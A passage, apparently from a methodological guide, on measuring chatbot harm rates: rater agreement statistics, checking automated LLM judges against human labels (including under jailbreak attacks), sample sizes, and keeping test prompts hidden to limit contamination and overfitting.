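The same caution applies to less extreme data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and models grade AI answers, raters answered yes to one question 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, but random labels with the same share of yeses would have given an AC1 of about 0.74.

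Agreement on harmful answers alone is more informative. It is

2 × (both say harmful) / (harmful labels from the first rater + harmful labels from the second)

For the safer chatbot this is 10 / 60, or 17%, so when one rater called an answer harmful, the other usually didn't. *Multi-Label Agreement* recommends reporting this figure and its counterpart for harmless answers alongside an overall coefficient. Agreement that an answer is harmless is also useful evidence, provided the raters considered the answer. A rater who clicks "harmless" without reading will agree with a careful colleague nearly every time, so it helps to include a few answers the team already knows are harmful.

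The simplest solution is to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures. The counts also show how much the raters' disagreements could change the harm rate. For the safer chatbot, the rate is 0.5% if both raters must judge a response harmful and 5.5% if one is enough. For the unsafe chatbot, the rates are 47.5% and 52.5%.

Counts are especially useful for individual hazards, because dividing the data can make the labels in each part more lopsided. For example, *RedactionBench* calculated alpha separately for text that should nearly always be removed and text that should nearly always stay. Alpha was low for both, even where raw agreement was high.

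### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers compare their agreement coefficient with 0.667 or 0.80. These cut-offs come from Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher who developed alpha for analysing newspapers, television and other media. His textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. The cut-offs began as a working policy in a 1960s study of television and were not based on a calculation of the consequences of errors. Krippendorff also wrote that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

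The practice of calling agreement "substantial" comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. In 1977 they labelled kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They were discussing two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and they said the divisions were arbitrary.

A fixed threshold has some value if a team chooses it in advance, because the team can't lower its standard after seeing the results. But the words used to describe kappa values can mislead. If each rater marks 3% of answers as harmful, a "substantial" kappa of 0.61 means that the second rater disagrees with nearly four in ten of the first rater's harmful labels.

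Measured agreement also depends on the number of labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts judge 1,440 answers from Arabic chatbots. Kappa was 0.714 (substantial agreement) when they counted the labels as safe or unsafe, but 0.598 (moderate agreement) when they used three labels.

A better justification for an agreement threshold is the claim the labels have to support. Suppose the medical team wants to show that the harm rate is below 1%, and two raters label answers to 600 unrelated prompts. One finds no harmful answers and the other finds five. They agree on 99.2%, but the first rater's labels give an upper bound of 0.5% and the second's give about 1.7%. The claim depends entirely on those five disputed answers, so the team has to settle them whatever the kappa is. If both raters' labels had given bounds comfortably below 1%, a mediocre kappa would matter much less, though the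 team would still have to worry about harms that both raters missed.

### How many answers two people should label

Having two people label everything is expensive, so most teams do it only for a sample. Abdelnasser and colleagues started with 10,754 candidate prompts. Two experts independently judged 500 of them and agreed on whether the prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time (kappa 0.820, 95% interval 0.754 to 0.880). The experts then divided the remaining 10,254 prompts between them, which cut the total work by 47.7% compared with both experts labelling every prompt.

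That seems a sensible way to filter a large set of prompts, but it leaves some errors. If the other prompts were like the sample, a second rater would have disagreed with about 570 of the single labels. If the original rater was wrong in half of those cases, nearly 290 labels are wrong. Because the interval extends below 0.80, the sample can't show that the labels meet Krippendorff's higher standard.

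Tang and colleagues used a smaller sample of 198 outputs. The experts' kappa was 0.781 (interval 0.685 to 0.866) for 158 representative outputs and 0.748 (interval 0.570 to 0.910) for 40 borderline ones. The second interval is so wide that their agreement on borderline outputs could have been anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

A rough formula for the margin on either side of kappa is

margin = 1.96 × √[p_o(1 − p_o) / n] / (1 − p_e)

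where n is the number of items that both raters labelled. For the 500 Arabic prompts it gives 0.065, close to the published interval. Turning the formula round gives the sample a team needs. The table assumes a true kappa of 0.80 and two raters who mark equal shares of answers as harmful.

| Share each rater marks as harmful | Answers needed for a margin of 0.10 | Answers needed for a margin of 0.05 |
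|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 550 |
| 10% | 410 | 1,650 |
| 3% | 1,300 | 5,200 |
| 1% | 3,900 | 15,500 |

These numbers grow quickly because a random sample of a safe chatbot's answers contains few harmful ones for raters to agree on. The sample must be larger still when answers are related. Tang and colleagues resampled whole cases when they calculated their intervals because different models' outputs for the same case may be related. The medical team should resample whole templates for the same reason.

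The team can avoid labelling thousands of harmless answers by choosing a sample with a higher share of harmful ones. Abdelnasser and colleagues aimed to split the 1,440 chatbot answers evenly between those that at least one automatic safety filter had flagged and those that none had. Of these answers, 610 counted as unsafe. A medical team whose chatbot never seems to fail could add answers from a weaker chatbot.

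The kappa from such a sample applies only to that mix of harmful and harmless answers. In the earlier example, raters with a kappa of 0.78 when half the answers are harmful might have only 0.27 when 1% are. A team that enriches its sample should say so and also have two people label some ordinary answers.

### How many people should label each answer

A double-labelled sample shows how consistent the labels are. Researchers at Google instead studied how many ratings per item a benchmark needs for a comparison between two models to give the same result when repeated with new ratings. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on several collections of human ratings, including 123 people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

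One study found that the usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and that reliable results often took more than ten. For a fixed total number of ratings, extra items helped more than extra raters when checking whether a model matches the majority label, but extra raters were essential for capturing the full range of opinion. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

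Three or five raters may not be enough to judge a contested answer reliably. If 60% of all possible raters would call an answer harmful, the majority of a random panel of three will call it harmful only 65% of the time. That rises to 68% with five raters and 75% with eleven. If 90% of all possible raters would call the answer harmful, the majority of a panel of three will do so 97% of the time.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, presented at EACL, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing datasets have enough responses per item to compare two models with a reliable significance test. For many common measures, even 5 to 10 responses per item from each model and each team of raters were not enough. An earlier study, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, found that more raters are needed as the two models become more alike.

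The number of ratings needed varied widely between datasets. Homan and colleagues looked for the smallest total that would reveal a simulated difference between two models, using three measures of performance. On the MHS dataset, 200 ratings with one rater per item were enough for two of the three measures. On HS-Brexit, the total was 10,000 to 20,000 ratings, with 50 to 100 raters per item. The figure of 1,000 ratings is therefore a best case, and a team can't assume that it applies to its own data.

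The figure of "more than ten" raters comes from studies that treat differences of opinion as part of what a benchmark should measure, so it is not a general minimum. A safety team that only wants to know how often answers break a written rule is closer to the majority-label case, where Korn and Welty favour more items.

When the harm rate is averaged over all the raters' labels, the earlier formula for runs per prompt also gives the most efficient number of raters. The cost of a rating replaces the cost of a run, and kappa replaces ρ. If a new prompt and its answer cost $20 and a rating costs $2, the formula gives one or two raters when kappa is 0.8, four when it is 0.4 and about eight when it is 0.14.

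Averaging more labels makes individual scores more consistent. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one rater's grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable, but the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula from educational testing predicts the gain:

reliability of k raters = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the reliability of one rater. Three raters at 0.571 give 0.80. Starting from 0.14, it would take about 25 raters to get that far, so it would usually be better to rewrite the rule.

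Averaging keeps every false alarm, which is a serious drawback when harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 1%, the two raters who catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones would report a rate of 2.9%, and averaging in more raters like them would not change that estimate. Taking the majority vote of three such raters would lower it to about 1.1%.

The team can get nearly the same benefit with little more than 1,000 ratings instead of 3,000. One rater reads all 1,000 answers, and two others read the 29 or so that the first rater flagged, mixed with some unflagged ones so that they can't guess why they are seeing them. An answer counts as harmful if at least one of the two confirms the flag, which gives a measured rate of about 0.97%. Nobody corrects the harmful answers that the first rater missed, so a second person should read a random sample of the unflagged answers,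 and the first rater should be someone who tends to flag too much.

### Is low agreement a fault or a real difference?

All these methods assume that there is a right label to find, but not everyone who builds safety benchmarks accepts this. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited all five through their professional contacts or social media, so the interviews show what positions exist but not how common they are.

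Some of the developers saw low agreement as a problem to fix. One, who worked in industry, said that reliability was necessary but not sufficient for validity, and that even famous benchmarks with clear right answers, such as image recognition tests, had serious reliability problems. Another, who was building a mental health benchmark, found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. That team held large group discussions with its experts and ran several rounds of labelling, which was very hard to schedule.

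Others thought low agreement reflected real differences in how people judge safety. One developer pointed out that people in different parts of the world may have different stereotypes in mind when they judge whether an answer is offensive. On this view, a benchmark should cover the whole range of opinions instead of pushing raters towards one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, argues that when demographic groups consistently disagree about the same scenario, the disagreement is information about whose values the benchmark favours. It recommends that developers state whose values their labels reflect, such as those of experts, policymakers or the people affected.

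The same review found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. *Between Rigor and Reality* cites this as the share that disclose uncertainty about their labels. But the figure also counts uncertainty from unstable models and the choice of test items, so it doesn't show that 94% of developers have examined how far their raters agree. Developers who tried to reduce uncertainty mostly used voting and agreement statistics.

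Both views can be right about different answers in the same dataset. If one rater missed that a dose was ten times too high, checking the correct dose settles the disagreement. If two raters read "serious risk" differently, the team needs a clearer rule. But a pharmacist and a patient may both understand an answer about overdoses and still disagree about whether an adult should be able to get it. To tell these cases apart, the team can ask raters for a short reason with each "harmful" label. It can also check whether pharmacists and patients agree more within their own group than with the other group. If they do, more training will probably just teach one group to give the other's answers.

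### What to do with disputed items

Developers who see disagreement as a fault often drop the items that cause it. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, used five AI models to label each item and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Ten people then labeled each item in a sample, and on average their labels matched the benchmark's 81.6% of the time. So even when at least four models agreed on a label, people sometimes disagreed with it.

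Dropping the items that raters disagree on makes the remaining labels more reliable, which is useful for checking whether a system can handle clear cases. But it also makes the test easier, because those items are often the hard ones for systems. A benchmark without them can't measure how a system behaves near the line between safe and harmful.

Dropping disputed answers after a test is worse, because it can hide harm. Suppose two raters label 600 answers and agree that 10 are harmful and 560 are harmless, leaving 30 in dispute. If the team leaves those 30 out, the harm rate is 10 out of 570, or 1.8%. The rate would be 1.7% if all 30 were counted as harmless and 6.7% if all were counted as harmful. When harm is rare, excluding disputed answers has almost the same effect as counting them all as harmless. It also favours a chatbot whose bad answers are vague enough to divide the raters.

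If the disputes come from mistakes or an unclear rule, the team should settle them and keep the answers in the count. If they come from a real difference in values, a single label would hide it, so the team can instead keep every rater's label and report a separate harm rate for each group, for example 2% according to pharmacists and 5% according to patients. A hospital deciding whether to use the chatbot can then choose which group's judgement to rely on.

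## How to check an automated judge against human labels

A team that tests every new version of a chatbot on thousands of prompts can't have three people read every answer. Most teams use an automated judge instead, usually a language model with the scoring rule in its instructions. To find out how far they can trust its scores, they have people label a sample of the same answers and settle any disagreements, then treat the final labels as correct.

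### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can mistakenly pass a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 0.2% are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
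| Judge flags | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 1.2% of the answers, six times the true harm rate, and only 15% of the flagged answers are harmful. There are 499 harmless answers for every harmful one, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones produces about five false flags for every harmful answer.

As with human raters, the problem doesn't show up in overall agreement, because the judge's labels are still right for 99% of all answers. The judge's kappa of 0.26 shows that there is a problem but not which kind of mistake causes it, so the team needs both error rates.

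### Correcting the harm rate

The flagged answers are a mixture of harmful answers that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0118 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI judges. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones.

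When harm is rare, a small error in the estimate of the judge's specificity can change the corrected harm rate a lot. If specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, the same flagged rate would give a corrected rate of 0.76% instead of 0.2%. If it were 98.5%, the formula would give −0.36%, which is impossible and suggests that the assumed specificity is probably too low. Sensitivity has much less effect here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 0.2% to about 0.23%.

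Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

where F is the flagged rate among n answers, h is the corrected harm rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to check the judge. If the team somehow knew the error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the example would run from 0% to about 0.44%. If it had estimated them from 1,520 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, the interval would run from 0% to about 0.8%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from the specificity.

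Ignoring the judge's mistakes is worse than having a wide interval. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 30% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw labels almost never contained the true rate, while intervals corrected for its mistakes contained it about 95% of the time.

A result with no flagged answers also needs correcting for the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags none of 600 unrelated answers, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.5%. Dividing by the sensitivity gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.55% if the sensitivity is 90%, or 1% if it is 50%. A judge with a specificity of 99% would also flag about six of 600 harmless answers, so if it flags none, the team should check whether it is working.

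### How many answers people should label

For a margin of error on either side of an error rate, the number of labels is roughly

1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

| What the team wants to know | Margin | Answers people must label |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of about 99% | 0.5 points | 1,520 harmless |
| Specificity of about 99% | 0.1 points | 38,000 harmless |
| Sensitivity of about 90% | 10 points | 35 harmful |
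| Sensitivity of about 90% | 5 points | 140 harmful |

These numbers assume unrelated answers, so a team whose prompts share templates needs more.

The 140 harmful answers are harder to get than the 1,520 harmless ones. At a harm rate of 0.2%, people would have to read about 70,000 randomly chosen answers to find 140 harmful ones, so the team has to oversample harmful answers, as it does when measuring agreement between raters.

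Lee and colleagues also work out how to split a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless answers. For the judge in the example, the split that gives the narrowest interval for the harm rate under their variance formula is about 165 harmless answers for every harmful one. (Their simplified rule gives only about 27 to one, because it uses the flagged rate in place of the harm rate, and the two differ widely here.) But at 165 to one, a set with 1,520 harmless answers would have only about nine harmful ones for estimating sensitivity. A team that also wants to interpret clean results should set a minimum number of harmful answers.

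The human-labeled sample also needs enough harmful answers of each kind. Suppose it contains 80 blatantly harmful answers and 20 with subtle dosing errors, and the judge flags 79 of the first group and 11 of the second. The judge's overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses almost half of the dosing errors.

### Choosing and weighting the sample

The team can get harmful answers from a collection that people have already labelled. If it draws 140 harmful and 1,520 harmless answers at random from the collection, it doesn't need to weight them, because it calculates sensitivity only from the harmful answers and specificity only from the harmless ones. But the collection has to resemble the chatbot's answers, because a judge might catch the crude failures of a weaker chatbot and miss the more polished failures of a better one.

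The team can also use the judge's flags to find harmful answers, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose people label all 118 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the 9,882 that the judge passed. They find 18 harmful answers in the flagged group and one in the passed sample. Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 18 of 19 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 95%. But each answer in the passed sample represents about 9.9 passed answers, so the one miss counts as 9.9. The weighted sensitivity is 18 / (18 + 9.9), or 65%, and the estimated harm rate is 27.9 / 10,000, or 0.28%. Weighting also raises the estimated specificity from 91% to 99%.

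Even the weighted sensitivity is uncertain when misses are rare. If the judge missed only two harmful answers, a random sample of 1,000 passed answers would contain neither of them about 81% of the time, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. By the rule of three, even if a sample of 1,000 has no misses, there could still be about 30 among all the passed answers, so the true sensitivity might be as low as 38%. The team can improve its chances of finding misses by using a stricter second judge to flag suspicious passed answers, having people label more of those, and giving them their own weight in the estimate.

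This kind of sample can also estimate the harm rate directly, without the correction formula. The options compare as follows in the example, with roughly the same amount of human work for each.

| How the team uses about 1,500 to 1,600 human labels | Approximate margin around a harm rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates, then correct the flagged rate | ±0.6 points |
| Label random answers and ignore the judge | ±0.2 points |
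| Read every flagged answer and about 1,400 random passed ones | ±0.1 points |

When harm is this rare, the judge is much more useful for finding answers that people should read than for counting harmful answers, even if the count is then corrected. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correcting a judge's count works better than labelling random answers. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers would meet it only if it flagged fewer than about 0.14% of harmless ones. None of the seven current judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, although one did on an easier benchmark.

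### How AILuminate checked its judges

The AILuminate v1.0 benchmark combines several judges. Some are open models that MLCommons trained further for the benchmark, and others are general language models with special instructions. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single ready-made judge could be biased towards systems from the same developer.

MLCommons collected answers from several AI systems to its practice prompts and hired two companies to label a sample. Three human raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons used these labels to train the judges and adjusted their thresholds. It then combined the judges in the way that gave the lowest false-safe rate (the share of harmful answers judged safe) and the most repeatable results. It keeps the exact models and the combining rule secret so that developers can't build the same judges into their systems as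 filters.

Ghosh and colleagues say that the combined judges flag too many harmless answers because of this choice, and that judge errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. But they report neither the number of labelled answers nor the error rates of the combined judges, so outsiders can't apply the correction to AILuminate scores or check how well the judges catch harmful answers.

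AILuminate partly compensates for judge errors by grading each system against a reference system scored by the same judges. A system is "Very Good" if its unsafe rate is at most half the reference's and "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's. But false alarms don't cancel out when one rate is divided by the other. Suppose the judges had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the true harm rates were 0.2% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference. The measured rates would be about 1.2% and 1.9%, a ratio of 0.62 instead of 0.2, and the chatbot would drop from "Very Good" to "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, which even a perfectly safe chatbot would almost certainly miss with judges of 99% specificity.

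For the later jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons reports that its version 0.5 judge has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, and says these rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. They can't replace the missing v1.0 figures, because the newer judge is an improved subset of the v1.0 judge, according to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025).

If those error rates held for ordinary answers, the judge would flag about 30% of a perfectly safe chatbot's answers. MLCommons illustrates the benchmark with a model that is safe 80% of the time before an attack and 60% afterwards, but with these error rates no model could score much above 70%. Either the judge makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, or the illustration uses true rates that the judge could not measure. The errors also shrink differences between scores. Youden's J is 0.53, so if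 the error rates stayed the same under attack, a true 20-point fall in safety would appear as a fall of about 11 points.

### Judges and jailbreaks

A judge's error rates may well change when the model it is judging is under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four widely used safety judges on answers that four open models gave to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers sent the requests in five ways, from asking directly to having another model rewrite the prompt until it worked. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired a labelling company for the rest.

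To save effort, people labeled only the answers that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with 1,437 of those flags, or 22%.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested the four judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench judge was right on about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, but on 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for a flag did not solve the problem. JailJudge's score for ranking Llama's harmful answers above its harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

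Combining judges didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three had all misjudged.

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged answers, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. A judge that does no better than a coin flip on the flagged answers could still be accurate across all answers. The judge in the 10,000-answer example is right 99% of the time overall, but only 15% of the time on the answers it flags. The study also can't measure overall sensitivity, because nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring rule. The human raters counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, and a judge built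 to look for usable details would apply a different standard.

The study's findings are more worrying for tests that make many attempts at each request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the prompt. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but ranked last when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

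### When to check the judge again

Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the harm rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they differ between the systems under test. Two AI judges marked exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but one judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

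The judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. A method that used human labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 15-point gap was too large. Even in mathematics, where the judge's quality seemed similar for both models, using the same error rates for both turned a near-tie into a false gap of 9 points.

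These were exam questions, but such differences matter even more when harms are rare. Suppose two chatbots both have a harm rate of 0.2%, but the judge's specificity is 99% for the first and 98% for the second, perhaps because the second gives longer warnings that mention dangerous doses. The judge would flag 1.2% of the first chatbot's answers and 2.2% of the second's. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates would give harm rates of 0.2% and 1.3%, so the second would seem more than six times as harmful.

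An update to the same chatbot can have this effect if it changes the style of the answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, cited by Schwinn and colleagues, found that adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The judge also needs a separate check in each new language. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in Indian languages, two native speakers of each language labelled 100 answers without knowing which model had written them. In Hindi, they agreed closely with the judge on whether an answer was safe (kappa 0.84). That is reasonable evidence that the judge can read Hindi, but 100 answers are too few to measure its sensitivity well. If 20 of them were harmful and the judge flagged 18, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

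Replacing the judge takes less new labelling than replacing the chatbot, because the team can run a new judge, or an old one with new instructions, on answers that people have already labelled. A new chatbot produces new answers, and people have to label some of them to find out how well the judge handles them. If the budget allows only one round of labelling, the safest choice is to label all of the new chatbot's flagged answers and a random sample of the passed ones, because the resulting harm rate doesn't depend on error rates from any earlier system.

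## How much of the dataset to keep hidden

If the medical team publishes all 600 of its prompts, any developer can prepare for them, and good results will gradually become weaker evidence of safety. This can happen in two ways without anyone cheating.

One risk of publishing test prompts is contamination, which happens when the prompts enter a model's training data. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may include published prompts and discussions of the right answers. A chatbot that has read a pharmacist's reply to a question about a missed dose of warfarin may repeat that reply and still give dangerous advice about other drugs. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming competition site Codeforces but none of 10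 recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

The other is overfitting, which happens when developers adjust a system to raise its score. Suppose a developer runs the 600 prompts, adds an instruction about missed doses, runs them again and keeps the change because the score improved. After 20 rounds, the chatbot may be somewhat safer, but some of the changes will have helped only on these prompts. This can happen even if the developer never sees the prompts, because the score shows which changes to keep. Hiding the prompts therefore does a lot to prevent contamination but only slows overfitting.

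### Practice, official and reserve prompts

The usual solution is to divide the prompts into three sets. Developers can use the practice set as much as they like. The official set stays hidden and produces the scores that people rely on. The reserve set stays unused until the dataset's owner needs fresh prompts.

AILuminate v1.0 has a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts. MLCommons drew both at random from its suppliers' prompts, so any difference in difficulty should be due to chance. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons published 10% of the practice set to show what the test is like, offered the rest on request and kept the official set confidential. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. On its website, MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, which would make contamination of the practice scores more likely.

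Testers can overfit too. If the medical team keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until the hidden results look reasonable, it has fitted the judge to the hidden set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends making such adjustments on separate data. It suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result.

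### Keeping related prompts together

The medical team's prompts come from 60 templates with ten variants each. If the team randomly splits the 600 prompts into a practice half and a hidden half, there is about a 90% chance that both halves will contain variants of every template. A developer who sees the practice half will then know every template in the hidden half.

Suppose the chatbot fails on every variant of six templates, which gives a harm rate of 10%. The developer finds all six in the practice half and adds a fixed warning for questions with those wordings. The harm rate falls to zero on both halves, but the chatbot would still fail on about 10% of new templates. Comparing the two halves wouldn't reveal the problem, because both scores improve equally.

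If the team instead puts 30 whole templates in each half, about three of the six bad ones will be in the hidden half. The developer can fix the three in the practice half, but the harm rate in the hidden half will stay at about 10%, which is the correct rate for new templates.

The same applies to any prompts that share a solution, such as translations of one question, light rewordings, or different requests inside the same jailbreak. The safest approach is to group these prompts before splitting the dataset, then assign each group to one set at random. MLCommons has its suppliers' templates, so it can check whether any group appears in both sets.

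Keeping each template's variants together leaves fewer independent cases in the hidden set. If variants always pass or fail together, finding no failures on 30 hidden templates gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, compared with 4.9% for all 60. Writing more templates would fix this, whereas splitting up the variants would only hide the problem.

### How large the hidden set should be

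The hidden set has to be large enough to support the claim by itself, since developers may have prepared for everything else. A fixed percentage doesn't ensure this. Hiding 20% of 600 unrelated prompts leaves 120, and finding no failures on those gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate. Hiding 20% of 24,000 leaves 4,800 and lowers the bound to 0.06%. In a footnote, the International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is what typically matters.

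A team needs 473 unrelated hidden prompts to show that a harm rate is below 1% while allowing one failure. If it has 600 prompts in total, it could release 127 for practice, but it would have far too few to show this separately for each of 12 hazards. AILuminate has 1,000 hidden prompts per hazard, so a test with no failures would show that the harm rate for each hazard is below 0.3%, if the prompts were unrelated and the judges made no mistakes.

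A small practice set is enough to show developers what the test covers and to reveal common faults. It needs to be larger if the team also wants it to detect overfitting.

### Checking for overfitting

If a chatbot does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice set. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the team divides it by its standard error:

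standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates on the practice and hidden sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. Suppose the rates are 1% and 2%. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, so the one-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors. With 12,000 in each, the standard error is 0.16 points and the gap is more than 6 standard errors, which chance almost never produces.

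AILuminate can therefore detect this gap over the whole test, but not reliably for a single hazard. Even if nobody had overfitted, about a third of the time at least one of the 12 hazards would show a gap of at least 1.8 standard errors in the direction that suggests overfitting. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2% with a one-sided test, a team needs about 1,825 prompts in each set.

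Related prompts weaken the check. With a design effect of 1.9, as in the earlier example of ten variants per template, the gap on 12,000 prompts would be about 4.6 standard errors instead of 6.4. The check also relies on the hidden prompts being drawn at random, because otherwise the gap might exist only because they are harder.

A chatbot may have improved even if it does worse on the hidden set than on the practice set. For example, if its harm rate was 4% on both sets before the developer's changes and is now 2% on the hidden set, the improvement is real, though smaller than the practice score suggests.

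The hidden score can be wrong even when there is no gap between it and the public score. If the hidden prompts have leaked, or if the developer has received many scores on them, the public and hidden rates may both be too low. To check, the team needs to compare the hidden set with reserve prompts that no developer has seen. The reserve has to be about as large as the sets in the first comparison, and it is no longer completely fresh after one use.

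### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

Suppose a version of the chatbot passes if it gives no harmful answers to 299 hidden prompts. A version with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 versions with that rate and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Versions of the same chatbot tend to fail on the same prompts, which lowers this figure, but it stays above 5% unless the versions always pass or fail together.

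Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest result.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses each score to design the next version. The theory of how to limit this dates mainly from 2015. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, illustrates the danger with a simulation. It used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each containing 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin toss. The numbers were unrelated to the labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%.

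A simulated analyst then looked for numbers that seemed related to the label in the training set and kept those that showed the same relationship in the holdout set. A predictor combining 500 of them appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set but was no better than guessing on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout set to decide which numbers to keep, though never to train the predictor in the usual sense.

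Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the holdout set. It compares the results on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knows. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout result with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the size of the holdout set, so a set twice as large would allow about four times as many.

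Thresholdout is hard to apply to rare harms. In the simulation it ignored differences of less than about 4 percentage points, which is too coarse for a test that has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 2%. According to the theory, a tolerance one-tenth as large requires roughly 100 times as much data.

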